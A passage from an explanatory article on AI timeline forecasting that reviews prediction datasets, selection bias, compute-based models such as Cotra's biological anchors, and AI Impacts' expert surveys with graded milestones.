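| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike. Half of the people outside these fields expected to wait more than 75 years, compared with about one in twelve AGI researchers. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years in every group except the outsiders, but he called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts' version of the list has only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% of them is seven people.

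### A shorter and cleaner list

AI Impacts had also corrected the list itself. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results that had been counted as single predictions, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. After it added a few predictions that the original search had missed, the list had 65.

Predictions made before 2000 and those made from 2000 onwards placed AI a similar number of years ahead. For any given number of years, the shares of the two groups that expected AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. But most of the 65 predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity is only weak evidence that predictors learned nothing from half a century of research.

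Six predictions from before 1980 all gave a wait shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole list. This would happen by chance only about 1.6% of the time, so the early predictors who published dates were probably more optimistic than later ones.

Their colleagues may not have been so optimistic. The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was a wait of fifty years, which AI Impacts ranks as the third-longest among eleven surveys. The figure is imprecise because Michie apparently offered no answer between 20 and 50 years.

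### How selection can make a field look too optimistic

Even an unbiased group of forecasters can leave a record that looks over-optimistic. Suppose ten researchers in 1980 each predict when AI will arrive, and their dates fall at ten-year intervals from 1990 to 2080. If AI arrives in 2035, five of them expected it too early and five too late, so the group as a whole had no bias.

Now suppose that only the four who expect AI within forty years think it worth writing about. Their dates are 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020, and the median is 2005, thirty years too early. Someone who collects the published predictions in 2012 finds that three out of four have failed. Even if all ten had published, the same three would have failed by 2012 and the other seven would still be open, so every prediction that anyone could grade would have been too early.

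The real collection has gaps of this kind. Armstrong noticed that no prediction made before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away. In the early decades, sceptics tended to call AI impossible rather than give a date, so they don't appear on his graphs. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original list recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

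Surveys should suffer less from this problem, because they also ask people who have nothing exciting to say. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements from similar groups. About half the surveys gave later medians than the statements and the rest gave roughly the same ones. AI Impacts put the overall difference at around a decade. The AI researchers whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed gave a median of 2062, compared with 2051 for AI researchers' public statements. The comparison is rough, since AI Impacts had to guess which groups were similar.

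The bias may be greater because optimists tend to enter the field. Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both fields and futurism, though the last group had only six people. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that the bias among AGI researchers is probably no larger than the roughly two-decade gap between them and other AI researchers. The bias could be much smaller, because AGI researchers may know something that the others don't.

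Selection also undermines another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. They found that the 15 predictions that had already failed gave waits similar to those in the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. But a prediction can have failed only if its date has passed, so failed predictions should tend to have shorter waits than the whole set. AI Impacts argues that if they don't, recent predictors must be giving fewer long waits than earlier ones did, so the two generations differ. The similar spacing before and after 2000 is a better, though still weak, reason to suspect that people still predict AI in the old way.

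The 65 predictions also come from a small social world. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them belong to three groups:

- Five are by the first AI scientists, from before 1971.
- Eighteen are by futurists who emerged in the 1990s and mostly knew one another through mailing lists such as Extropy Chat.
- Twenty-three come from Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012.

These add up to 46 of the 65. Muehlhauser puts another 29 under "other", for a total of 75, so his counts either contain an error or overlap.

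Kruel interviewed a varied group, including a mathematician, a historian and Shane Legg, but he asked them nearly the same questions within about a year. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that a search by people with contacts in machine learning would have found different predictions. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the dates, including the cluster around twenty years.

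### What survives and what people still repeat

Sotala maintains that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive, even without the comparison with laypeople. He points out that experts disagree widely, that many past predictions have failed, and that people rarely become skilled at this kind of task. The disagreement is the strongest of these points, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert or on which predicted dates have already passed.

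The argument about skill comes from research on expert judgement in general. People learn to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI can do neither. Armstrong and Sotala add that it is much easier to predict how long "grind" will take than when somebody will have an "insight". Managers can estimate a video game's release date reasonably well, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters who treat AI as steady work therefore have to show that it needs no new ideas, which many don't try to do.

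The cluster at 15 to 25 years survives as a weak pattern in a small and unrepresentative collection. Sarma and colleagues (2026) call it "moving horizon" bias and warn that the dataset is limited. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) less carefully calls the cluster a "clear prevalence". It also repeats that expert predictions are "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", without mentioning Grace's correction nine years earlier. The report uses these findings to argue that nobody should be very confident about when AGI will arrive, a conclusion that the disagreement among experts would have been enough to support.

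## Forecasts based on computing power

Some forecasters calculate a date for AI. They estimate how much computation an AI as capable as a person would need, measure how much is available now, and extend the trend until it closes the gap. The calculation takes one line:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(computation needed ÷ computation available)

The logarithm is the number of times the available computation must double. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication) and that the largest training run so far used 10²⁴. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If available computation doubles every two years, closing the gap takes about 40 years.

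Suppose the forecaster has set the requirement a thousand times too low. The true figure is then 10³³, which takes ten more doublings to reach, so the AI arrives 20 years later than predicted. That delay is small for such a large mistake, which explains why people use the method even though nobody knows the requirement well. Mistakes about the doubling time matter more because they affect the entire wait. If computation doubles every year instead of every two, the original 40 years become 20.

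The formula only gives a date for the hardware. Anyone who uses it to predict when AI will arrive must also assume that somebody will know by then how to turn the hardware into an AI.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of this approach, summarises Moravec's prediction as strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts".

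Moravec raised his estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions a second in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He started from the retina, which engineers partly understood because they had written programs that detect edges and movement. He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large. Although this requirement was ten times his previous one, he predicted that cheap machines would meet it earlier, in the 2020s, because he thought hardware was improving faster than before.

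Moravec was about right on hardware. A graphics card that Nvidia sold for $1,599 in 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. But the fastest supercomputers had passed his 1988 figure by 2002, and nobody had human-level AI in 2010. One reason is that an AI has to learn before it can do anything, and learning takes far more computation than running the finished program. The language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train in 2020. A machine running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would have needed almost a century to train it.

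In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's 1998 estimate, or nearly eight more doublings. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, but graphics cards at roughly that price were hundreds of times slower than his estimate. He lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In both books he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029.

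The 1999 book also contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the 95 public predictions of AI, recruited volunteers to grade them. Their grades for the 2009 predictions were split about evenly between right and wrong. For 2019, 34 volunteers graded 105 statements and judged more than half of them plainly false. Kurzweil was much more generous when he graded himself in 2010, calling 127 of 147 predictions for 2009 (86%) correct, including 12 that he considered only "essentially" correct. The volunteers had no reputation at stake, so their grades deserve more trust, though many of the statements are vague enough for honest graders to disagree. The lists also cover far more than AI, including transport, medicine and the arts.

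Kurzweil's date for the Turing test looks better. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute version in 2025, four years before his deadline. His bet with Mitchell Kapor, which is still open, requires a harder test in which each judge interviews each contestant for two hours. His date may prove right, but he expected engineers to succeed by scanning the brain and copying its methods, whereas language models learned mostly from text.

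### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed forecast of this type in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods available in 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much.

Her central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because engineers might design less efficient systems than evolution had. From the proportions of existing neural networks, she inferred that such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her formula for the cost of training it was:

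training computation = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and *P* is its number of parameters. *K* × *P*^0.8 is the number of examples it must learn from, a relationship she took from experiments on smaller models. *H*, the "effective horizon length", is how much experience each example takes. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one learning to master a new field of mathematics might need months of experience for a single example.

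Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, since anything from one second to several years seemed plausible to her. She therefore split the neural-network estimate into three and added three other comparisons with biology, which gave her six "anchors". She gave each a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | What training would take | Operations | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
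| Lifetime | 1,000 times a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples lasting seconds or minutes | near 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | About as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | between short and medium | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples lasting hours or days | between short and long | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples lasting months or years | near 10³⁸ | 15% |
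| Evolution | All the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

The evolution anchor shows how rough the estimates are. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm and performed 10,000 operations a second. Multiplying that by 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time and by 10¹⁶ seconds gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations.

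She also gave zero probability to requirements below 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ operations in 2019 at a cost of around $1 million. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would already have built it.

The other half of the forecast concerned what people could afford. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out the main assumptions:

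- The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040. Spending would eventually grow only as fast as the largest national economy.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

With these inputs, the chance that someone could afford the computation needed was 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's overall median estimate for transformative AI was 2050.

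In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised the probability of its arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now required less of a model for it to count as transformative. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This also made it more plausible that the model could be trained on short tasks, since a program that writes and tests code gets feedback quickly.

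Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful as the chip she had used in her estimate, and large companies paid about 40% of the rental price and kept their chips busier. Her starting point was therefore nearly ten times too low, a gap equal to about eight years of the hardware progress she had assumed.

### Which inputs were wrong

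In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. He multiplies growth in physical computation by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective" computation. Cotra had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which updates a model Tom Davidson built on Cotra's in 2023, also uses Epoch's data and gets about 12-fold growth a year.

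| Yearly growth | Cotra's assumption | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Physical computation in the largest runs | 2.8× | 3.6× to 5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective computation | 3.6× | 10.7× to 12× |

Cotra's growth rate of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective computation by about 600 over five years. Growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 140,000, so Cotra's figure is too low by a factor of about 230. The assumption of slow algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 65, and the rest comes from physical computation.

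She came fairly close on spending. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train. Her forecast of $1 billion was 2.5 times that, but she foresaw most of the boom in spending, since she had predicted a fiftyfold rise from the $20 million she expected for 2020.

Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study of six image-recognition programs. In that study, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model can yet do. She warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

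Alexander explains that efficiency improves more slowly on an easy task such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the simple improvements, than at the frontier, where many remain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that better training techniques and data give a threefold gain each year. The study Cotra relied on found that the computing power needed halved every 16 months, a gain of only 1.7 times a year. Her adjustment made the error worse, but most of it was already in that study.

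Alexander reports that Davidson's model, with the corrected growth rates, gives 2030 as the date for AGI. He considers this a success for Cotra's method, because correcting two numbers, or even one, would have produced a forecast much like today's. But the corrected date has not yet been tested. Alexander is comparing it with current expectations, which could also be wrong.

The correction also depends on more than measured trends. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, faster growth moves the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The further move to late 2028 comes from also assuming that AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure the update describes as hard to ground empirically.

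*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that estimating how much computation AGI needs was the difficult part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander had found that the choice of anchor hardly affects the forecast. The high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This shows that the forecast is stable, but the estimated computing requirement could still be wrong, and nobody will know the true requirement until somebody has built the AI.

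### Can the brain tell us when AI will arrive?

Yudkowsky objects to the comparison with the brain itself, rather than to any single input. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, he points out, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once a computer uses 20 watts, because brains and computers use electricity so differently. He thinks comparing their computation doesn't help predict the date either, because the amount a task needs depends on the method, and researchers keep changing the method.

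Even a perfect estimate for the methods of 2020 would therefore be out of date long before 2050. New methods should bring AI sooner, but nobody can say by how much. Yudkowsky compares AI with flight and nuclear weapons, which some people foresaw without being able to say when. He admits that he made bad predictions as a teenager.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism addressed assumptions her report doesn't make. She was estimating what it would cost to build transformative AI by training one enormous network with the methods of 2020 if nobody found anything better, not claiming that people would build it that way. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits.

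This defence works for the claim that transformative AI is fairly likely this century, but not for the median of 2050, which many readers treated as a best guess. If better methods will probably bring the date forward, 2050 is closer to a late estimate than a middle one. Yudkowsky said this before the measurements were available, and opinion has since moved in the direction he expected.

Alexander gives Yudkowsky only part of the credit. Yudkowsky expected a new approach that would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees no sign of one by 2026. Larger models trained on more data have kept improving in fairly predictable ways. The main change came in 2024, when companies began to let models do much more computation before answering, but Alexander doesn't think this was large enough to explain Cotra's error. Still, her worst input was the rate at which methods improve. Researchers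 found many small improvements instead of the large one Yudkowsky expected, and the effect on her forecast was similar.

Others criticised how the model handles uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her range for the computation needed covers more than 20 powers of ten, while she spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she used single values for the growth rates when she should have used ranges. If she had allowed for algorithms improving two or three times as fast, the model would have given a probability of arrival by 2030 much higher than 8%.

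A forecaster with this many uncertain inputs can also adjust them, perhaps without noticing, until the answer looks reasonable. If Cotra had chosen a higher figure for algorithms, she might have chosen a lower one elsewhere. In 2022 she acknowledged such pressures, writing that most of her friends believed in short timelines and that a large change of mind could make her earlier work look unreasonable.

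### Comparison with unaided judgment

The best available comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and experts predicted several of the quantities Cotra had used. The superforecasters expected the largest training run to cost only $35 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar found that, by Epoch's estimates, the cost had already passed that figure in 2023. The superforecasters were also further off than Cotra on the price of computation, partly because they had to forecast retail prices. Their task should have been easier than hers, since they made their predictions two years after her report and for an earlier date.

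The superforecasters did better on algorithms, expecting the required computation to halve every 1.6 years. This was still too slow, and their question covered only image recognition. When Hadshar put their median inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090. The superforecasters themselves were even more sceptical, giving AGI a 13% chance by 2070.

For the date itself, Epoch AI has set the model beside forecasts that people made by judgment:

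| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors model | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 2040 |

The model's median is seven years earlier than the surveyed researchers' but nine to thirteen years later than the two forecaster groups' medians. A model that uses only base rates puts the median after 2100. The forecasters had seen two more years of progress than Cotra had in 2020, and each group was predicting a somewhat different event, so there is no good evidence yet that calculating a date works better than judging one. Cotra's calculation was more accurate than the superforecasters' judgment on spending and prices, though. She also published every input, so other people could find out which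 ones were wrong, which they can't do with a survey answer.

The forecasts in the first column will be settled first. If the predicted AI arrives by 2030, the model's 8% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.85 and Metaculus's forecast 0.50. If it doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.08.

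## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Surveys can collect predictions from researchers who would never publish one. In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed people at a lecture series in London, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom surveyed the hundred most-cited AI authors, members of a Greek AI association, and attendees of three conferences, two of them about AGI. The median predicted date across these groups was 2040. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates, so the result depended partly on which conferences the surveyors chose.

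AI Impacts reduces this problem by writing to every author it can find from leading AI conferences and journals. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions.

### Who answered and how the answers become one date

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, explains the procedure. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts pays respondents, about $50 each in recent years. Each person sees a random selection of the questions, so the survey can include more questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and on average 96% of the people who see a question answer it.

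AI Impacts collected answers for the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that survey come from a Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

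| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2059 figure comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, but Grace and colleagues later reported the same survey's result as 2060.

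These dates are calculated from each respondent's three answers. Some respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and others give the probability that it will arrive within each of three stated numbers of years. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves. AI Impacts averages them and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%, rather than the median answer.

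Suppose three people's 50% dates are 2035, 2050 and 2100, with a median of 2050. If their probabilities for 2050 are 75%, 50% and 10%, the average is 45%, so the reported date, when the average reaches 50%, is somewhat later than 2050. The result also depends on the type of curve fitted to each person's answers, because three answers leave much of the curve's shape undetermined.

The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The drop between 2016 and 2022 was mostly due to the passage of time, as the predicted date moved only two years earlier. The date then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also surveyed a wider pool of researchers in 2023, which may explain part of the change.

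Following the same people over time would avoid that problem. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that went back to some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. They also expected several nearer milestones sooner than before. Researchers first surveyed in 2019 gave dates similar to those from 2016.

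### Every task or every occupation

HLMI covers every task, and full automation of labor covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for full automation of labor should therefore be no later than the one for HLMI, but in every survey it is more than fifty years later.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that AI Impacts asked some participants about HLMI and others about occupations, so nobody had to give both dates and notice the contradiction. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap between the dates must come almost entirely from the questions rather than from one group being more optimistic than the other.

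One difference is that respondents answered questions about particular occupations before the question about all occupations. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may find it harder to imagine machines doing everything than someone who reads an abstract definition. The definitions also differ slightly, and according to Portfolio, the surveyors think this may explain part of the gap but say the reason for its size is unclear.

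In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. He compares them with the public in a 2010 poll, in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals" to do so. Many of the researchers had spent their careers on problems like computer vision or robot arms, and may never have considered when machines would do everything.

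Some accounts make the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation look more reasonable than it is. Sarma and colleagues, for example, say the 2023 survey used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. Respondents could reasonably expect AI to meet that definition decades before full automation, but the survey used a stricter one.

The wording of the question has a smaller but still noticeable effect on forecasts for narrower tasks. In 2016, respondents whom AI Impacts asked to name a year gave AI a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar objects into classes by about 2020. Those asked for a probability gave it the same chance by 2026, about six years later.

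Adamczewski gives equal weight to the answers to both big questions. Combined this way, the median expert in the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation, of tasks or occupations, by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is so wide partly because the two questions got different answers. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the later of two answers to nearly the same question.

The changes over time are easier to interpret because each question kept its wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date moved 12 or 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. Both dates moved earlier again in 2024. Before 2022, the HLMI date had moved earlier while the full automation date had moved later, from 2138 to 2164.

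### How the milestone forecasts turned out

HLMI has not arrived, so the best available test of the forecasts is the list of 32 narrower milestones that AI Impacts included in both its 2016 and 2022 surveys. In June 2023 Alexander published grades for the forecasts of these milestones, using the median date for each.

By Alexander's count, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the 2016 panel expected, while six others had come late or were overdue. The early ones included transcribing speech in various accents and writing simple Python programs, both expected in 2026. The overdue ones were mostly games and physical tasks, such as beating the best StarCraft players and folding laundry. The panel expected AI to write a high-school history essay by 2023 and to win at poker by 2019, and Alexander judged both dates exactly right.

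The even split depends on some borderline judgments. His table contains at least seven late or overdue milestones, not six. It also counts speech transcription and building a 3D model of a scene from a video as achieved, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. If neither had been achieved, only four milestones were early, and the 2016 panel looks somewhat too optimistic.

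The 2022 panel did much worse. When Alexander graded its forecasts, AI had already reached nine of the milestones, and the panel's median dates for all nine were still in the future. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. Alexander says these eight fell outside the panel's 90% confidence intervals, but the range from the 10% date to the 90% date is an 80% interval.

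The count of nine early milestones and no late ones by June 2023 is weak evidence of bias, because the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024 and nothing could yet be late. The eight milestones that arrived before their 10% dates are better evidence. If the panel had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 would ever arrive that early.

Those eight mistakes were also not independent. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, had met five of the milestones at once, so anyone who failed to foresee one capable language model would have missed all five. The panel had expected these milestones to take between four and ten years. They included answering factual questions better than an expert who can search the web, and explaining a computer's moves in a game.

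The panel also predicted future dates for things AI had already done, which the release of ChatGPT can't explain. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. It expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in 2025, although AI had been able to do so since 2021. AI Impacts had kept these milestones so that the two surveys would match. Some respondents may have assumed that the questions were only about things AI couldn't yet do, and so interpreted them as describing harder tasks. But the panel gave similar dates for the tasks that ChatGPT was about to master, which AI really couldn't do yet.

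The panel was also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the panel expected AI to master a task and how soon AI did. The panel expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds first, but AI had still not mastered it.

### Four milestones in 2026

Four of the milestones show how far the grades have changed since 2023, and how much some of them depend on judgment.

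| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 | 2027 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 |

The Putnam is an annual contest for university students in the United States and Canada. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek didn't test the model under exam conditions, and the problems had been public for almost a year. If this result counts, AI reached the milestone about 26 years earlier than the 2016 panel predicted and two years earlier than the 2022 panel predicted.

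The theorem milestone is harder to grade. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which Klainerman (2026) cites in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. A checked proof establishes that a theorem is true, but an editor also has to decide whether the theorem is interesting enough to publish.

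The full wording in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* is stricter than Alexander's summary. It requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and without help, and to come up with the theorems too. A grader who cares mainly about the proofs could say that AI reached this milestone in 2026, forty years before the first panel's date. A grader who insists that AI choose the theorems independently would need to know how much OpenAI's staff contributed.

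The survey's standard for laundry was the quality and speed of a typical clothes shop employee. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, but such a demonstration gives little evidence of how fast the robot works or how often it fails. To compare their speed, someone would have to time robots and shop staff folding the same clothes.

The Angry Birds milestone takes the least judgment to assess, since a match against the best players produces a score. Alexander counted it as unmet in 2023, three years after the date the first panel had predicted, and it is unclear whether a program has beaten the best players since. The panels badly underestimated progress in mathematics and overestimated it in Angry Birds, so shifting all their dates earlier or later would have made some of them less accurate.

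### Did the dates move with the calendar?

Alexander wondered how researchers could forecast so well in 2016 and so badly six years later. They may choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current date. A task that seemed six years away in 2016 would then still seem six years away in 2022. If AI could do the task by 2023, the first forecast would be off by one year and the second by five, although both panels had answered in the same way.

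He tested this by comparing each milestone's median date in the two surveys, which were six years apart. The date would stay the same if researchers kept predicting the same year, and would move six years later if they kept predicting that the milestone was the same number of years away. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two. The mean shift was only about one year later, because three dates had moved much earlier: theorems by 29 years, the Putnam by 24 and writing a bestselling novel by 14.

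However, few of the milestones moved by about three years. Eight moved by exactly one year, from 2026 to 2027, and twelve moved by five years or more. The one-year shift is less impressive than it looks, because the typical answer for those eight tasks went from one round number, ten years, in 2016 to another, five years, in 2022.

Many of the median forecasts in both surveys were round numbers. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away, for tasks as different as translation, building Lego sets, winning at poker and discovering the laws of physics in a virtual world. All six milestones that Alexander counted as early for the 2016 panel had a median of exactly ten years. The panel's apparent accuracy therefore comes partly from a sensible general guess that many tasks would take about a decade, and less from knowledge of each task.

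Researchers' forecasts don't always stay a fixed number of years away. If they did, the HLMI date would have moved to about 2067 between 2016 and 2022, but it barely changed. The next survey came only fourteen months later, in 2023, so the milestone dates would have moved back by about a year. Instead, as IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports, researchers moved 21 of the 32 dates earlier. They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new one. They revised their forecasts strongly after seeing progress that the 2022 panel hadn't anticipated even a few months ahead.

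### Objections to the surveys

Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't answer. One forum user commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Grace replies in the FAQ that the invitation doesn't mention risk and that about 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 reached the end. She adds that surveys with very large invitation lists typically get a response rate of around 10%, and that a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%.

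A survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample, so her evidence about who answered is more useful. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence against the claim that worried people inflated the risk figures, but weaker evidence about whether the sample skewed the predicted dates.

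AI Impacts found that people with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond and expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the companies that build the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from. These researchers see new systems first, but they may also be more optimistic than researchers elsewhere, so including more of them might not make the forecast more accurate.

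A more serious problem is that respondents give their answers little thought. They take about 15 minutes to complete the whole survey, and quick guesses would explain the round numbers and the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, which can reveal confusing wording but doesn't help when respondents have no opinion to report. Grace concedes that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. She defends asking for them because governments have to make decisions that depend on the future of AI anyway, and she would rather they used rough estimates from many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few.

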